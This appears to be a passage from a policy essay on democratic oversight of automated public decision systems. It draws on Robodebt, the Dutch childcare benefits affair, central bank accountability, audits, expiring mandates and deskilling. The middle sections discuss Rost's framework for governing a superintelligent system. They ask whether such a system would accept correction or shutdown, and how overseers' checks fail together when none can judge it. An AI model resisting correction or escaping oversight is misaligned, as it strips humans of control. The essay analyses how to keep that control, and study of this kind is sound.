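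The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have moved a case to the second tier, which usually published them. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also failed to share information internally. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

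The appeals could therefore protect the people who brought them while the department kept sending the same demands to everyone else. Other forums had more effect:

| Forum | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tribunal, first tier | From 2016 | Decisions in favour of many individuals |
| Federal Court, test case | November 2019 | The government conceded that averaging was unlawful in one woman's case |
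| Federal Court, class action | 2019 to 2021 | A$112 million, and legal force for promised refunds |
| Royal Commission, a public inquiry | 2022 to 2023 | Thousands of documents made public |
| Federal Court, second settlement | June 2026 | Up to A$475 million more in compensation |

The test case concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the government stopped relying on averaging alone after receiving legal advice about the court challenges. The government stopped more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

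The courts depended on the documents they received. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made public many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used these to allege that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent, and the government agreed to the second settlement before any court had tried the allegation.

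Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems that appear in its cases. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he assessed the plans, thought they would have forced the government to deal with Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. The reforms also work only if somebody appeals, so they would not reveal the benefits agency's wrong awards.

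### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software selected parents for investigation, but officials and the courts did most of the harm. The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality. If a document was missing, or a parent hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution, officials could demand back the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

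A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that December. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority.

Appeals failed here because the country's highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority. The court read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who proved she had paid nearly all her childcare fees could still lose her entire benefit. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, but an ombudsman cannot order it. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pressing for the files. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019, about five years after the authority stopped those families' payments, and the government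 resigned in January 2021.

Neither system exceeded human expertise. The Australian one did division, and the Dutch one sorted files for officials to read. The two affairs therefore provide little evidence about whether a public can control software that outperforms it. They do show that forums can fail even when the fault is simple, so giving overseers more technical knowledge would not be enough. In Australia, the tribunal understood the fault, but the department didn't have to apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone else's case. In the Netherlands, the court could have corrected the fault only by rejecting the rule it was enforcing.

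In Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), Perry Keller and Archie Drake argue that public-interest organisations should challenge such rules directly. Lawsuits usually concern harm to particular people, but a system can harm a whole society while harming each person too little to justify a case. Amato's lawyers did roughly what Keller and Drake propose, choosing one debt that could expose the method behind the rest. Keller and Drake admit that these organisations appoint themselves, need a lot of money and often work with profit-seeking law firms. In the second Robodebt settlement, the company that funded the litigation received A$35 million.

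### How legislatures control central banks

Legislatures already control some bodies that know more than they do. The Bank of England decides interest rates, but the government sets its 2% inflation target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Members of parliament question the governor in public, and the government chooses each new governor. In extreme circumstances, the Treasury can take back control of interest rates for a limited time.

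Parliament could control the benefits agency in a similar way:

| Control | Central bank | Benefits agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited mandate | It sets interest rates but not taxes | It decides disability claims but can't change the threshold |
| Published target | 2% inflation | At most 2,000 wrong refusals and 1,500 wrong awards a year, with a maximum error rate for each illness |
| Testimony | The governor explains missed targets | The director answers questions after the auditor has reported |
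| Appointment and removal | The government chooses the governor | The minister can replace the director, and the agency can replace its software supplier |

The inflation target works partly because a separate statistics office, not the bank, collects prices and publishes the inflation rate. The agency's targets would likewise mean little if the agency decided which of its own refusals were wrong.

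Even with a good measure, people can disagree about who is to blame. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, members of parliament could see without training in economics that the Bank of England had missed its target. It was much harder to tell how much of the miss came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and how much from the bank raising interest rates too late. The bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Overseers can turn to someone like Bernanke as long as some outsider is as expert as the body they oversee.

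### Rost's six tests

Rost asks what would happen if no such outsider existed. According to Rost, theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To test this assumption, Rost imagines one superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so hostility doesn't cause the problems that remain.

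The framework has six dimensions, and Rost tries each on an existing institution before applying it to the imagined system:

| Dimension | Question | Existing institution | Kind of failure in the imagined case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can the public judge the reasons for its power? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a forum see what it does, question it and impose consequences? | Central banks | Contingent |
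| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Contingent, though disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design might fix it |

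A contingent failure depends on the present state of technology. For example, a forum might get better answers from the system if researchers learned to interpret its workings. A design failure persists whatever the technology, but new institutions might address it, for example by using several systems instead of a single one whose breakdown would be catastrophic. Failures that need new theory are worse, because nobody yet knows what public justification or effective contestation would mean if people could not follow the system at all.

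In 458 BC the Roman Senate gave Cincinnatus emergency powers for up to six months, and he resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Social expectations and the risk of consequences made correction possible by helping to hold a dictator to his term. Rost considers why a superintelligent system might accept correction. It might share our values, but that assumes we have solved the problem of giving it those values. It might be built so that it has no choice, but nobody has demonstrated how to do that. It might be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligent system in question. Rost leaves open the possibility that it might reason its way to accepting correction because it needs people's trust.

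In the comparison with central banks, Rost argued that checks weaken together when overseers can't judge the body they oversee. Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and a regulator each miss a serious fault one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all rely on one report by an expert who misses the fault one time in five, all three will miss it 20% of the time. In the imagined case, public reason, accountability and contestation all depend on somebody being able to evaluate the system.

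Robodebt suggests that checks can lose their independence for reasons other than a capability gap. Cabinet, the tribunal and the first class action could all have understood income averaging, but each depended on what the department chose to tell it. Publishing the tribunal's decisions would have made those checks independent again, but it would not do the same for checks that all depend on an ability nobody has.

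The framework is also stricter than it needs to be. A proposal that fails on any dimension is judged inadequate, yet Rost accepts that existing institutions don't fully pass all six. By that standard we would have to abolish bodies that most people have good reason to keep. The six questions are more useful for finding an arrangement's weak points than for passing or failing it.

### Whether the framework guarantees its own answer

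The framework takes its standards from democratic and republican theory, in which citizens are expected to understand and contest power. Applying these standards to a system whose expertise citizens by definition can't match may seem to guarantee a bad result, but Rost replies that they give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for instance, while sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. The paper adds that a failure may reveal a limit of the theory as well as a fault in the system.

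The reply works for resilience and subsidiarity, since relying on a single system is dangerous whether or not people understand it. It is less convincing for legitimacy, where the result depends on the further assumption that a system limited to reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage. That assumption may be false, because some policies, like some proofs, may be much easier to check than to find. For example, a system might find a better way to schedule hospital operations that any manager could understand once she saw it. Whether superhuman decisions would usually be like that is an open question.

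Rost also considers replacing the single system with several that check one another. Suppose three systems decide every disability claim, each is wrong 3% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 265 of 100,000 claims instead of 3,000. But if all three systems make the same 2,000 errors, perhaps because their developers used the same medical records, the majority will be wrong about 2,030 times. Officials could investigate the roughly 3,000 other claims on which the systems disagreed, but nothing would draw their attention to the 2,000 that all three got wrong.

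Using several systems would still make it easier to switch one off, which helps with resilience, and would give a claimants' organisation a rival opinion to cite. But someone has to choose the systems, decide what happens when they disagree and notice if they stop being independent. Overseers who can't judge one system may not be able to do these things either.

### Auditors who can get in and be heard

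Automation can also make an agency easier to supervise. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, points out that a legislature's wishes can get lost when they are carried out by thousands of officials, who each have some discretion and may be lazy. Software applies the goals set by its designers, who must state them precisely. He argues that this need for precision could push lawmakers to write clearer statutes. In his view, the public keeps control as long as the people who design, test and audit the software answer to the public.

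Robodebt shows what can happen when that condition fails. The software did what its designers wanted. Previously, the discretion of compliance officers, who might have phoned an employer, had protected people. But the department used a single formula, which an outside auditor could have tested in an afternoon if anyone had sent one.

Coglianese compares decision software to a thermometer. A food inspector doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it is accurate. He suggests agencies validate software partly by comparing its results with those of the existing process. At the benefits agency, the system and the officials would disagree about roughly one claim in ten if their errors were unrelated. The comparison alone wouldn't show which was right, so the auditor would have to establish the correct answer in a sample of those disagreements.

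The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and their fairness. It also recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. These measures would have quickly exposed the scheme's income averaging. If experts couldn't understand a system by reading its code, the power to run test cases would matter more than access to the code.

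A legal audit requirement achieves little if operators decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers without one weren't necessarily breaking the law, because they had wide discretion to decide that it didn't cover their tools. Outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer with no published audit was exempt or breaking the law.

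Who pays the auditor also matters. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. It bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but the platform still chooses whom to hire. For the benefits agency, Parliament could avoid that problem by having the national audit office appoint the auditor. Parliament should also let the auditor choose her own cases, visit without notice and publish without the minister's permission. The agency should have to answer each finding by a fixed date, since otherwise a careful report might have no more effect than the tribunal's rulings on averaging.

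### Mandates that expire

An audit is more likely to matter if the agency needs a favourable decision afterwards. Parliament could authorise the system for three years and require the auditor to report three months before that period ends. Members would then have to decide whether to renew the authorisation, rather than wait for a scandal before reconsidering it.

Parliament also has to decide what happens if it doesn't vote. If the system carries on, busy members can renew it by doing nothing. If it stops, claimants may go unpaid, so members will feel obliged to renew it whatever the audit found. The law could instead let the system keep making awards after its authority expires, but not refuse claims. Payments would continue, and the growing number of undecided claims would put pressure on Parliament to vote.

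A fixed mandate also slows the spread of a successful system. Rost describes three ways its role can grow. Legislators may keep giving it new tasks because it did well at the old ones. In a crisis it may act beyond its powers, and people may approve afterwards because it helped. The boundary of its task may also be unclear. The benefits agency's system might be extended to housing benefit after a good year, used to cut payments in a budget emergency, or applied to fitness for work because that seems close to disability.

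Each kind of growth needs a different limit. Parliament can require a new law and a separate trial for each new benefit, since accuracy on disability claims is poor evidence of accuracy on housing claims. It can write emergency rules in advance, with an early end date. Courts can settle disputes about what a mandate covers. These limits don't prevent Parliament from handing over one task after another by proper votes, so members should also review everything they have delegated each time they renew a mandate.

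### Being able to do without the system

Parliament can credibly threaten to withdraw the system only if the agency could manage without it. Suppose an official needs three hours to decide a claim. The agency would need 200 officials to decide 100,000 claims a year, but after a few years of automation it might have 20. If they took six months to train recruits, at least 45,000 claims would pile up in the meantime, so the minister would have no practical way to use the legal power to end the contract.

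The people who remain may also get worse at the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers keep their skill through practice, and that they lose this practice as the system improves. The evidence it cites doesn't establish this. Rising AI test scores don't measure human skill, and the experiments in which pilots trusted faulty automation don't show a loss of skill, since skilled pilots can make the same mistake.

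Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of it.

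Some skills may fade faster than others. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. Their hand flying was mostly sound, but many had trouble with the mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. If benefits officials are similar, they might still know how to fill in every form but lose the ability to tell whether a medical report makes sense.

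Such a loss would make withdrawing the system more harmful over time. While officials are wrong in 8% of cases, ending the system would cause 5,000 extra errors a year. If lack of practice raised their error rate to 12%, ending it would cause 9,000. The agency could slow the decline by having its 20 officials decide 10,000 randomly chosen claims a year without the software, which would cause about 500 extra errors. That is a lot of errors to accept for practice, and Parliament might prefer officials to practise on old claims whose correct answers a panel has already established. This would harm no one, though officials might take less care when no one's income depended on the result.

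To avoid having to replace the system with people alone, the agency could keep a simple points table that is wrong in 6% of cases, its own copy of the claims data, and a contract that lets another supplier take over. Parliament could also withdraw the system for a single illness, which requires far fewer staff than withdrawing it altogether.

A yearly drill would show whether these preparations work. For one week, the agency would switch the system off, decide new claims using the points table, and have its officials handle the appeals. That would cause about 60 extra errors among 2,000 claims. The agency could look for these errors and correct them once the system was back on. If payments ran late during the drill, Parliament could pay for more staff or a better substitute before it next voted on the mandate.
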